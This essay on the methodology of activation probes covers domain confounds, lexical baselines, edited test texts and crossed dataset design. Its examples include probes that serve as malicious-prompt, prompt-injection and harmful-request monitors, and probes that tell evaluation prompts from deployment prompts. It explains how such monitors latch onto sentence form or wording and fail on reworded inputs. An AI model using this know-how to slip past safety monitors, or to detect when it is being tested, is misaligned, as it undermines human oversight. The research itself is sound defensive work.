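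### Coefficient retention

Fomin also wanted to know which features of the activations depended on a particular dataset. He converted the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and trained a probe on those. Let w_j be the weight of feature j when the probe is trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) its weight when dataset i is left out. The retention of the feature is

r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

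A value near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. A value near 0 means that at least one dataset was responsible for nearly all of it, and a negative value means that the weight changed sign. Here is an invented example with three datasets:

| What the feature responds to | Weight with all datasets | Without A | Without B | Without C | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
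| Requests to ignore instructions | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Email headers | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| Blocks of code | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

Email headers count as a sign of malice here only because of dataset B. If B consists of malicious emails and the other datasets contain few emails, the headers are a shortcut.

Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B. These counts depend a lot on the cutoff. On Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 7 shortcuts and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 28. Six of the 14 were active at clearly different rates in malicious and benign texts, so comparing those rates would not have identified them as shortcuts.

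A valid feature can also have low retention. If only one dataset contains attacks hidden in tool outputs, a feature that correctly detects such attacks will lose its weight when that dataset is left out. Low retention shows that the evidence for a feature comes from one source, which is a reason to inspect the feature but not enough to dismiss it.

When Fomin removed all 14 flagged features, the mean AUC on the mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. If those features had caused the gap, removing them should have raised the held-out score. He concludes that other features carried much the same information and made up for the loss, so he doesn't claim that the flagged features cause the gap and uses retention mainly to make explanations of individual classifications more reliable.

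### Language proficiency

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested probes for how well a learner knows a language, which is a graded concept. They used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine corpora in seven languages. Each essay had a level on the Common European Framework of Reference, which runs from A1 for beginners to C2. They merged the top two levels, leaving five, and trained five types of probe on activations from seven embedding models, which are language models built to represent texts as vectors.

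They scored the probes by quadratic weighted kappa. If the levels are numbered 1 to 5, this is

κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between predicted and true levels) / (the same quantity if predictions and true levels were paired at random).

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, random pairing scores 0 on average, and predictions worse than random score below 0. Because the differences are squared, placing an A1 essay at B1 is penalized four times as much as placing it at A2.

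Average kappa across all the probes was 0.587 on a random 20% of the essays and 0.379 on held-out corpora. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned properties of the corpora, such as language, topic and task, instead of a general measure of proficiency.

Knowing only which corpus an essay comes from helps predict its level. Over three quarters of the essays in one English corpus are at B2 or above, compared with two of the 806 Italian essays. A classifier that recognised only the corpus, and gave every essay that corpus's average level, rounded to the nearest whole level, would have a kappa of about 0.23 on all the essays together. Its kappa on any single corpus would be 0, because it would give every essay the same level. Some of the fall in scores may therefore come from losing this shortcut.

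However, the same study provides evidence that vocabulary isn't the whole explanation. Its baseline used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length, yet its score also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336. That drop is just over half the probes' average drop of 0.208, so something that affects even these three measurements must have changed between corpora. The probes' advantage over the baseline shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so little of what they had learned beyond surface measurements carried over to a new corpus.

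### Smaller falls

Other probes have transferred better. *TriLens* (2026) compares three detectors of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) on four benchmarks. Each detector was trained on one benchmark and tested on all four. The best detector's mean AUC fell from 0.907 on the benchmark it was trained on to 0.848 on the others. The other two fell from 0.825 to 0.738 and from 0.778 to 0.678. These falls of 6 to 10 points are similar to the smaller gaps for malicious prompts, even though each detector was trained on only one benchmark.

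*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether a model's reasoning will lead to a correct answer. A probe trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, did nearly as well on the much harder OlympiadBench as a probe trained on OlympiadBench itself, even with its threshold still set on GSM8K. Transfer in the other direction was slightly worse. Both datasets consist of mathematics problems, so they probably have far more in common than an email archive and a set of jailbreaks do.

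A good held-out score can be misleading if the domains share the same shortcut. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports a probe that distinguishes two ways of framing a moral question. When each of four sources was held out in turn, the probe reached at least 90% accuracy on three of them, but it reached only 59% on questions rewritten to avoid the wording of the benchmark's templates. Similar templates in several sources would explain both results. Fomin likewise says that his own test will underestimate how far scores fall on real traffic if the datasets were built in similar ways.

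### Other reasons for a fall

Accuracy may fall on a held-out domain because the threshold no longer fits. In the additive model of activations, a new domain adds the same amount, w·m_d, to the score of every text in it. If benign texts in the new domain score between 1 and 2, malicious ones score between 3 and 4, and the threshold is 0, the probe marks every text as malicious. Its accuracy on a balanced set is then 50%, but its AUC is 1.0 because every malicious text scores higher than every benign one. If accuracy at the fixed threshold falls but AUC does not, the probe still ranks texts correctly and needs a new threshold.

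In Fomin's test, the best threshold shifted between datasets, ranging from 0.01 to 0.73 on a probability scale, while he used 0.5 for all of them. But the probe also ranked texts less well on some datasets. Its AUC ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, so no threshold would have made it reliable on BIPIA. A shifted threshold is also a problem for a monitor, because its operator may have no labelled texts from the new domain to correct it with. The shift may itself be a domain effect, since a probe that ignored the domain would not score all of that domain's texts higher.

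This comparison only works if the AUC is calculated within each domain. Fomin pooled the predictions for all the datasets to get 0.912, so that figure also depends on how malicious texts scored by one probe rank against benign texts scored by another. David and colleagues report both the mean AUC within datasets and the pooled AUC, which were 0.844 and 0.747 for one small neural network and 0.814 and 0.796 for the linear probe. Some of Fomin's 8.4 points may therefore reflect scores that aren't comparable between probes.

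AUC can't be computed for a domain with only one class. David and colleagues' linear probe recognised only 0.4% of the texts in APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations with tool use, as benign. Without malicious texts of the same kind, we can't tell whether the probe could have ranked the two classes correctly. This is another reason to include both classes in every domain.

Class proportions can change a score even if the probe makes the same kinds of error. Accuracy on a dataset that is 95% malicious depends almost entirely on the probe's detection rate, while accuracy on a benign dataset depends only on its false-alarm rate. Reporting the two rates separately avoids the confusion. Kappa also depends on how widely the levels are spread. Suppose a probe places 30% of essays one level too high or too low, and its predictions have the same overall distribution as the true levels. It would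 score about 0.92 on one of the Portuguese corpora, where the essays are spread over all five levels, but only 0.54 on the Italian corpus, where 96% are at A2 or B1. Comparing the mean squared errors would show that the probe did equally well on both.

Holding out a domain can also change the class proportions in the training data. Removing Mosscap, which is entirely malicious, lowers the malicious share of Fomin's training texts from 47% to 41%. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied this effect with single examples held out. Removing a positive example makes the training data slightly more negative, and many classifiers then give slightly lower scores. Pooling the predictions for random data gave logistic regression an average AUC of 0.23 instead of the expected 0.5. Austin and colleagues keep the proportions constant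 by also removing an example of the opposite class. Fomin weighted the two classes equally in training, which should prevent most of this effect.

Labelling practice can differ too. In the learner corpora, some levels are averages of three raters' judgements, some come from standardised tests, some come from crowdsourced comparisons between essays, and one corpus uses the level of the course the learner was taking. The same essay could be B1 in one corpus and B2 in another, in which case even a perfect measure of proficiency would lose accuracy. To measure this effect, a researcher could have the same people relabel a sample from every corpus, without knowing which corpus each essay came from, and then score the existing predictions against the new labels. If the fall in accuracy disappears, the original labels were responsible for it.

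Scores may fall simply because the held-out domain is harder. For example, Koh and colleagues note that heads of wheat are more difficult to detect in photographs where the plants grow closer together. They recommend measuring the fall on a fixed test set, by comparing a classifier trained on the test domain with one that wasn't. On the wheat images, a detector trained partly on the test regions scored 63.3%, compared with 49.6% for one trained only on other regions. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of region rather than from harder images.

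In the table of malicious prompts, holding out Deepset lowered accuracy only slightly, from 80.2% for a probe trained on it to 77.7%. Its held-out score is well below the near-perfect cross-validation results mostly because Deepset is hard even for a probe trained on it. Accuracy on Jayavibhav fell from 94.5% to 69.1%, so there the change of dataset caused the low score. The accuracy of a probe trained on the domain is a somewhat generous estimate of what a general probe could achieve, because the trained probe can use that domain's own wording.

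In *Rule vs. Consequence*, the probe failed on only one source, possibly because that source is difficult. Its two kinds of question begin with nearly identical words, which leaves few surface differences to exploit. The paper also points out that leaving this source out barely changed the probe's direction, which had a cosine similarity of 0.835 to the direction from all four sources. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two probes shared most of their training data. Leaving out one of the sources on which the probe did well gave a lower similarity, 0.731. Training a probe on the difficult source alone would be more informative.

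Finally, a new domain may bring a new language. Fomin's probe detected only 55.8% of the attacks in a held-out set of multilingual jailbreaks, and language may be part of the reason. In the learner study, the Estonian and Arabic corpora had the lowest scores in the final layer of one model, but each was the only corpus in its language, so the effects of language and corpus can't be separated. English and Portuguese have two corpora each, so a researcher could test a probe on one English corpus with the other in the training data, then repeat the test after replacing those English training essays with an equal number in other languages. If the score changes little, the new language isn't the main problem.

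Another option is to keep the language constant. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes separate probes for Chinese and English stories, each trained and tested in one language, with one of eight scenario types held out each time. This also kept translations of the test stories out of the training data, where they could have given the probes examples of the held-out scenario.

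## How can one tell that a probe is reading vocabulary?

When a probe does worse on a held-out domain, something it relied on has changed, but the score alone isn't enough to identify it. A researcher can check whether it was vocabulary in four ways, listed from least to most work: count words, train a classifier on words alone, edit the test texts, or write new ones.

### Counting words within each domain

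Word counts require neither a probe nor a language model. For a given word, let p₁ be the share of positive texts that contain it and p₀ the share of negative texts. Its log-odds with the label is

L = ln[p₁/(1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀/(1 − p₀)].

L is 0 if the word is equally common in both classes, and positive if it is more common in texts with the concept. The researcher computes L over all the texts together, then separately within each domain (here, each subject).

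Suppose an urgency dataset contains medical and legal texts, and 85% of the urgent texts but 23% of the calm ones are medical. The word "patient" occurs in 70% of medical texts and 5% of legal texts, whether or not they are urgent. It therefore occurs in 0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 5% = 60% of the urgent texts and 0.23 × 70% + 0.77 × 5% = 20% of the calm ones. Its pooled log-odds is 1.81, even though it carries no information about urgency within either subject.

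The table adds two more words with invented frequencies. "Immediately" occurs in 30% of urgent texts and 10% of calm texts in both subjects. "Stat" occurs in 20% of urgent medical texts, 1% of calm medical texts and no legal texts.

| Word | L, all texts | L, medical texts | L, legal texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "patient" | 1.81 | 0 | 0 |
| "immediately" | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| "stat" | 4.49 | 3.21 | never occurs |

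"Patient" ranks above "immediately" in the pooled figures. The figures within each domain show that "patient" indicates only the domain, that "stat" indicates urgency in one domain, and that "immediately" indicates it in both. For the dataset of hospital notes and recipes, the last two columns would be empty, because neither domain has both urgent and calm texts to compare.

Rare words can have misleadingly high log-odds by chance. If a word occurs in only three texts, there is a one-in-eight chance that all three are urgent, in which case its log-odds is infinite. Adding 0.5 to every count makes it finite, but with 1,000 texts per class it is still 1.95, higher than for "patient". Setting a minimum number of occurrences removes most of these words.

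Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) used a similar method in *Detection of Abusive Language*, ranking the words in several datasets by their association with the "abusive" label. In one widely used collection of Twitter posts, the top words included "commentator", "announcer" and "football". Its compilers had searched for posts containing particular terms, and many of the sexist posts they collected were about women who report on sport. A classifier trained on that collection could learn to treat the word "football" as a sign of abuse.

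Word counts show only that a shortcut is available. To see whether the probe uses it, the researcher can compare the probe's scores on calm texts with and without the word "patient". If the texts with "patient" score much higher, the probe is probably responding to something medical, though not necessarily to that word. Counts of single words don't capture layout or sentence structure, so a list with no suspicious words doesn't rule out other shortcuts.

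### Lexical baselines

A lexical baseline combines the evidence from all the words. The researcher trains a classifier on word counts, using the same training and test texts as the probe, and reports both scores. Many baselines use TF-IDF, which multiplies a word's count in a text by ln(N/n), where N is the number of texts and n is the number that contain the word. A word that occurs in every text gets a weight of 0, while one that occurs in 1% of texts gets a weight of 4.6.

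Word counts alone are enough to detect some concepts. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for TF-IDF classifiers of toxicity and jailbreaking, and attributes them to distinctive vocabulary such as slurs. A probe that scores 0.95 on such data may be detecting only that vocabulary. A small training set tends to favour the probe over a TF-IDF classifier, because the classifier has to learn about each word from the labelled texts, whereas a language model's activations already reflect which words are related. The toxicity classifier scored 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts but only 0.836 with 500.

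In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to detect conversations in which a language model's output could lead to significant harm, and compared it with a lexical baseline on texts from outside the training data. When they asked GPT-4o for examples directly, it relied too much on particular words, so they had it describe pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, on more than 40 topics including pets, law and space. For each pair of situations, it wrote a pair of messages with the same language, tone and style and a similar length. Across the roughly 8,000 messages, they varied the language (English, French, German or Hindi), the length (about 20 to 200 words), the tone (casual, polite, angry or vulnerable) and the style. Probes trained on one of these variations did about as well on the others.

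They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which ignores word order, to find words that predicted the label. Its accuracy on the training data was 88.9%, though they don't specify whether this was before or after they filtered the texts. Words that predicted high stakes included "crisis" and "emergency", while "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" predicted low stakes. "Whiskers" presumably came from the texts about pets, which suggests that some domain vocabulary predicted the label even though the situations came in pairs. They then removed the texts with the most confounding words. In a blog post, McKenzie and colleagues describe this step slightly differently, as removing the classifier's most confident predictions.

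They tested the probe on six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, social media posts about mental health, and requests in several languages that were meant to elicit harmful answers. The probe's mean AUC on these datasets was 0.916, compared with over 0.99 on new texts from GPT-4o. Their best word-count classifier, which used TF-IDF, did significantly worse than the probe on the outside datasets. So the probe had learned more than which words in the training texts went with which label.

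The probe may still have relied on vocabulary. A TF-IDF classifier that learned "bleeding" from its training texts can't use "haemorrhage" if that word never occurred in them, but a probe can, because the model's activations for the two words are probably similar. The probe would then score higher than the classifier even if it only detected alarming words. The multilingual requests may have added to this advantage, since a TF-IDF classifier can't recognise words in a language missing from its training data.

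A fairer baseline is a probe on the model's initial token embeddings, which encode information about each token without its context. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) describes a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a description expresses. The probe was right 63.6% of the time at layer 11, compared with 54.5% on the initial embeddings and 54.6% for TF-IDF. Information about which words are related therefore added nothing in this case. The layer-11 probe's nine-point gain over both baselines must come from something later in the model, such as how the words combine.

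A probe can also beat the baseline overall without beating it on every class, which an average score alone doesn't show. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compares how well probes and word-count classifiers identify the kinds of step in a model's written reasoning. The probes did better overall in all three models. The main exception was decomposition, where stock phrases let the word-count classifier do slightly better.

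The probe and the baseline can score the same while using different features. If every urgent text in a test set contains alarming words, and no others do, a probe that detects urgency and a classifier that counts alarming words will both score 100%. When both make errors, the researcher can compare them. If each misclassifies 50 of 1,000 texts and their errors are unrelated, they should have about 2.5 errors in common. An overlap of 40 would suggest shared features, although ambiguous or mislabelled texts could also produce it. A better test uses urgent texts without alarming words and non-urgent texts with them, which the researcher usually has to create.

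### Editing the test texts

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, edited harmful requests to find out what probes for malicious prompts had learned. They took up to 500 texts from each of seven datasets of harmful requests and four of harmless ones. Their probes were support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, and used the last layer's activation at the last token. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, so the source predicted the label perfectly.

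Accuracy was consistently above 98% on new texts from the same two datasets. The researchers then trained probes on the harmless dataset Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, and tested them on three unseen datasets: Dolly, which contains only harmless instructions, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests. The table gives the accuracy for three of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful training data | Same datasets | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
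|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.8% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 84.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 89.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

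Wang and colleagues describe the falls as 15 to 99 points, but some on Dolly were as small as 4.2 points. The falls on harmful requests ranged from 56 to 99 points, and a badly placed threshold can't fully explain them. With Gemma-3-27B and ForbiddenQuestions, the probe marked about 10% of Dolly's harmless instructions as malicious but none of HarmBench's harmful requests. If the threshold were the only problem, the harmful requests would still have scored higher than the harmless ones. Sentence form is a more likely cause. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of instructions, so a probe could learn to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless.

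Wang and colleagues next trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up how strongly each word or short phrase is associated with one class or the other. On the original pairs of datasets, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. This mainly shows how easy the task was, because either a probe or a naive Bayes classifier could succeed by recognising the dataset, though Wang and colleagues take it as a sign that the probes may also rely on surface patterns.

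The edited texts are stronger evidence. The researchers asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb", for example, became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful requests and either Alpaca or Dolly still marked 63% to 92% of the edited requests as malicious.

Finally, GPT-4o paraphrased the edited requests, so that they kept their harmless meaning but lost their original form. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, with AdvBench and Alpaca as training data, were typical:

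| | Original sentence form | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | nearly all marked malicious (99.5% accuracy) | not reported |
| Harmless request | 79.4% marked malicious | 4.0% marked malicious |

Removing the harmful words made only a modest difference (left column). If the probes had relied mainly on words such as "bomb", they would have marked far fewer of the edited requests as malicious. Rewording the sentence made a large difference (bottom row). In this experiment, the probes relied more on sentence form than on alarming vocabulary, and neither is the same as harmfulness.

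The edits don't isolate form completely, because the paraphrases also changed ordinary words. If "how to make" occurred often in AdvBench and rarely in Alpaca, the probe could have relied on that phrase, which is both vocabulary and form. Some edits may also have been strange enough to affect the result. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested replacing harmful words with similar-sounding ones and gave "lauder clothes" as a substitute for "launder money", but a language model could easily read "lauder" as a misspelling of "launder". It would help a great deal to fill the empty cell by testing the probe on harmful requests that GPT-4o had paraphrased. If the probe still detected them, it would have learned something about harm as well as form.

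Wang and colleagues tested whether the probes rely on alarming words by using the harmless questions in XSTest, such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes marked 40% to 80% of these questions as malicious, and the researchers conclude that the probes also rely on alarming words. However, the probes had marked 63% to 92% of the edited requests as malicious, which contained no alarming words. Many XSTest questions resemble harmful requests in form, which could explain the errors. Comparing each question with a version that lacks the alarming word, such as "How to stop a Python process", would isolate the word's effect.

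McKenzie and colleagues made this comparison for a single message. Their probe classified a message about taking a food delivery out through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes until they deleted "emergency". This shows that the probe still depended on the word after training on varied and filtered data, but one handwritten example can't show how often this happens. They also plotted the probe's scores token by token. In one text, "money" and "launder" had the highest scores. In another, the probe reacted to "jammer" but gave more weight to "research" and "purposes", and classified the text as low-stakes. Such plots help in choosing which words to edit, but they don't prove that a word alone is responsible, because the activation at that word also carries information from the words before it.

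Wang and colleagues argue that reliance on surface patterns is inherent to probing. Logistic regression and a small neural network also had only about 23% to 30% accuracy on the edited requests, and probes on the first, middle and last layers all did badly on unseen data. But the source predicted the label in all of the training datasets, so a classifier on any layer could fit the labels by learning the source instead of harmfulness. The models themselves could recognise harmfulness. When the researchers asked three of them directly whether requests were harmful, they answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of each dataset. McKenzie and colleagues also trained their probe on much more varied data, and it transferred far better. The training data is therefore a more plausible cause of the failures than probing itself.

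A probe on a later layer doesn't necessarily depend less on words. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) describes linear probes that identify the input token from its activation at each layer. Their success didn't decline steadily with depth. The paper suggests that a model may remain sensitive to wording even at layers where the token is harder to identify.

### Writing new test texts

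Editing a text changes one thing at a time but keeps much of the original. Writing new test texts can remove a pattern that runs through the whole dataset, such as a template added to every source.

In *Rule vs. Consequence*, by Eugenie Shi, for example, a probe had to distinguish questions framed around a rule from questions framed around consequences. Shi took the scenarios from existing collections and added the questions using templates. A typical rule question began "Given the social rule that", and a typical consequence question began "Considering the outcomes and effects on those involved". In three of the four sources, opening phrases like these identify the class. In the fourth, both kinds of question begin with "Given that" and an excuse, and differ only in how they end.

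Shi therefore wrote 32 new items with different phrasing, half on moral and half on legal subjects. The table compares the probe with two TF-IDF classifiers, one using single words and one using word pairs, and with a handwritten rule based on words typical of each framing.

| Classifier | 240 benchmark items | 32 new items | 95% interval for the new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, single words | 100% | 50.0% | 34–66% |
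| TF-IDF, word pairs | 100% | 43.8% | 28–61% |
| Probe | 100% | 59.4% | 42–74% |
| Handwritten keyword rule | 87.9% | 75.0% | 58–87% |

The probe and the TF-IDF classifiers all had perfect scores on the benchmark, so it couldn't distinguish them. On the new items, the TF-IDF classifiers did no better than guessing, so their success had depended on the templates. The probe's accuracy also fell most of the way to the 50% expected from guessing. The keyword rule held up best, probably because a question has to indicate its framing somehow and Shi had chosen words that generally indicate it.

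The shared templates also explain why the probe still did well on three of the four sources when each was held out in turn. Holding out a source removes its scenarios from the training data, but the wording that marks the label remains in the other sources. Adding more sources with the same templates would not have helped. A researcher who adds her own questions, instructions or labels to existing texts should vary them as much as the texts.

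The new items don't show that the probe had learned more than the TF-IDF classifiers. By the Wilson intervals in the table, the probe's true accuracy could be anywhere from 42% to 74%. The probe beat the stronger TF-IDF classifier, which scored 50.0%, by 9.4 points, or three items out of 32. Shi reports this advantage as 15.6 points, which is the difference from the weaker classifier. Even if the probe had been right on every item that the stronger classifier got right, plus three more, a standard test for paired results would give a p-value of 0.25. Twenty of the items also come in pairs that share a scenario, so the set provides less information than 32 unrelated items would. An 80% chance of distinguishing a true accuracy of 60% from guessing, at the 5% significance level, would require about 200 independent items.

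*Structured but Silent* (2026) reports a larger test of this kind, using probes that identify which capabilities a query requires on three separate scales. The researchers tested the probes on 220 queries with misleading surface cues, where counting words should lead to the wrong answer. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B, and a query counts as correct only if the classifier was right on all three scales.

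| Classifier | Main test | Misleading queries |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Sequences of words or characters | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings from another model | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Probe | 94.0% | 60.5% |

The probe's lead over the word-count classifier doubled from 11 to 22 points, and with 220 queries this is too large to put down to chance. The probe therefore detected something the baselines could not. But its accuracy fell by 34 points, compared with 45 for word counts, so misleading wording probably affected it as well. Some of the fall may have occurred because queries written to mislead are harder.

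Unlike word counts, the sentence embeddings capture which words are related. They still did no better than word counts on the misleading queries, so information about related words is unlikely to explain the probe's lead.

### Why random labels don't help

Researchers also check probes by training them on random labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a version for properties of individual words, such as part of speech. They gave each distinct word a random label and used the same label wherever the word occurred. A probe can predict such labels only by memorising words. If it does nearly as well on them as on the real labels, its score on the real labels may also come from memorisation. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, and recommend probes with high selectivity.

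A text-level concept such as urgency has no direct equivalent, because most texts occur only once. Researchers often shuffle the training labels among the texts instead. Even a probe that memorises easily should then do no better than guessing on new texts, because nothing it memorises applies to them. A higher score would indicate a mistake, such as test texts that also occur in the training data.

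Neither check can detect a domain confound. In the urgency dataset, a probe that had learned only to recognise hospital notes would score nearly 100% with the real labels. Shuffling the labels would give hospital notes and recipes equal shares of "urgent" labels, so the probe's accuracy would fall to 50%. Shuffling breaks the label's link to both the concept and the domain, so the comparison can't show which of them the probe had used. A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang has the same weakness. It measures how easily a probe can learn arbitrary labels for many separate words, whereas detecting a domain takes only one direction in the activations.

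A probe can pass the shuffled-label check even when word counts could account for most of its improvement over guessing. In *From Encoding to Generation*, the emotion probe scored 10.6% with shuffled labels, about the 10% expected from guessing among ten emotions. With the real labels, the TF-IDF classifier reached 54.6%, and its improvement over guessing was 83% of the probe's.

Shuffling labels only within each domain is more informative. It keeps each domain's share of positive texts but removes any connection between label and concept inside the domain. In the medical and legal example, with equally many urgent and calm texts, a probe trained on these shuffled labels could still reach 81% on correctly labelled test texts by marking everything medical as urgent. If a probe trained on the real labels scores 85%, it does only four points better than the subject alone would allow. For the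 dataset of hospital notes and recipes, shuffling within domains changes nothing, because all the labels in each domain are the same. The probe would score nearly 100% both times, and the researcher would know that she can't separate urgency from the source with this data.

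## How should labels and domains be combined in a dataset?

In this section, "domain" means subject matter unless stated otherwise. In a crossed design, every domain supplies texts with and without the concept in the same proportion, so the domain signatures cancel. A researcher can cross format, source or author with the label in the same way. Several published datasets cross one of these but leave another correlated with the label.

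### A specification for urgency

Suppose a researcher wants 2,000 texts for urgency, drawn from medicine, law, finance, sport and software. She first defines a text as urgent if someone has to act within the next few hours to prevent a loss, a definition that works in all five domains. She then collects 200 urgent and 200 calm texts for each domain. Where she can, she writes them as matched pairs, alike in domain, form and length but different in urgency.

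| Subject | Urgent | Calm partner | Calm, with alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | The patient in bed 4 has stopped responding. Please come before you do anything else. | The patient in bed 4 has stopped coughing. Please come after you do everything else. | The crash team practised for a cardiac arrest on Tuesday, and everyone passed. |
| Law | The court will hear the eviction this afternoon, and nobody has filed our reply. | The court will hear the eviction next spring, and Priya has filed our reply. | The lecture covered emergency injunctions and last-minute appeals. |
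| Finance | The transfer must leave the account by five today, or the sale falls through. | The transfer can leave the account at any time, as the sale went through. | The chapter on the 1929 crash describes panic selling and bank runs. |
| Sport | The goalkeeper is hurt and play restarts in a minute, so get Sam ready. | The goalkeeper is fit and play restarts in a month, so let Sam rest. | Her book describes the club's desperate win in a sudden-death shoot-out. |
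| Software | The server is deleting customer records right now, and someone needs to stop it. | The server is archiving customer records as planned, and nobody needs to watch it. | The manual explains what "fatal error" and "critical" mean in old log files. |

Each urgent text has the same number of words as its calm partner and nearly the same structure. A probe can't use words that occur in both, such as "eviction" or "goalkeeper", to predict the label. The pairs therefore control for the narrow topic as well as the broad subject.

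The last column contains hard negatives, which are texts that lack the concept but have features usually found with it. Suppose 160 of the 200 urgent medical texts contain alarming words and none of the 200 calm ones do. A classifier that detects only these words is 90% accurate. If the researcher includes 50 hard negatives among the 200 calm texts, the classifier's accuracy falls to 77.5%, and with 160 it falls to 50%.

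She also needs urgent texts without alarming words, like those in the table. The grading rules for patients' queries in *CG-Probes* also separate urgency from alarming wording. A calmly worded "I no longer want to live" gets the highest grade for psychological urgency, and dramatic wording alone doesn't raise the grade.

Before training a probe, a researcher checks the dataset by counting the labels in each subject. Someone who knew only a text's subject would do best to guess the more common label in that subject. If each of five subjects has 200 urgent and 200 calm texts, this guess is right 50% of the time, which is chance level. If she then deletes 40 calm medical texts and 40 urgent sport texts because they contain errors, the dataset still has 960 texts with each label, but guessing from the subject is now 52.1% accurate. Accuracy returns to 50% if she also deletes each faulty text's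 partner, the text on the same subject with the opposite label.

She repeats the audit for everything else she has recorded about the texts, such as length, layout, source and author. When she splits the data into training and test sets, she keeps both texts of a pair in the same set. Otherwise, a test text could have a near-copy with the opposite label in the training data, which could make the probe look worse than it is. For a leave-one-domain-out test, each subject provides 400 texts, which gives a margin of error of about four percentage points at 80% accuracy.

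### Crossing format with the label

In the clearest test of a crossed design, Devbunova trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to distinguish evaluation prompts, which test a model, from deployment prompts, which come from ordinary users. The confound was format rather than vocabulary, because evaluation prompts usually look like exam questions and deployment prompts usually don't. Devbunova therefore assembled all four combinations of context (evaluation or deployment) and format (exam-like or not).

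The structured evaluation prompts were questions from the MMLU, ARC and GSM8K benchmarks. The free-form ones were opening lines from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about dialogue. The user requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. The language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote suitable requests as benchmark items, such as multiple-choice questions.

Devbunova trained one probe on only the benchmark questions and the original user requests, and another on all four types. The table shows the share of each type that each probe classified as evaluation, using activations from layer 24.

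| Type of text | Correct label | Format | Probe trained on two types | Probe trained on all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Dialogue openings | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | Deployment | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewritten user requests | Deployment | Structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained on two types had learned the format, so it also missed every dialogue opening. The probe trained on all four types was nearly always right. The results were similar at the other layers.

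However, the fall from 94.5% to 7.2% overstates the effect of crossing, because only the second probe was trained on rewritten requests. Devbunova trained it on 80% of the pooled texts and tested it on the rest, so the rewritten requests in its training data came from the same source as those in its test data.

A more serious problem is that the design crosses the label with format but not with source. Every text from ShareGPT is labelled "deployment", and every text from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K and MuTual is labelled "evaluation". A probe that recognised these five sources could produce all the results in the last column.

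The probe's perfect score on dialogue openings adds to this suspicion. The first line of a conversation usually gives little sign that it belongs to a test, so the probe may have detected the style of MuTual instead. Devbunova describes these texts as an approximation to conversational evaluation.

Devbunova also applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two safety benchmarks that were not in the training data. Both probes classified every prompt as deployment. Real users can send harmful requests too, so it may be impossible to tell from the text that these prompts come from a benchmark. Still, the result gives no evidence that the second probe can recognise evaluation prompts from new sources.

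A stronger test would hold out sources from both classes. For example, Devbunova could leave GSM8K out of training, then test the probe on GSM8K and on requests from another chat collection, rewritten by a different model. Getting both labels from the same source is harder for this concept than for urgency. One hospital can supply both urgent and calm notes, but whether a prompt is an evaluation depends largely on its source, so the best option may be to use several sources for each class.

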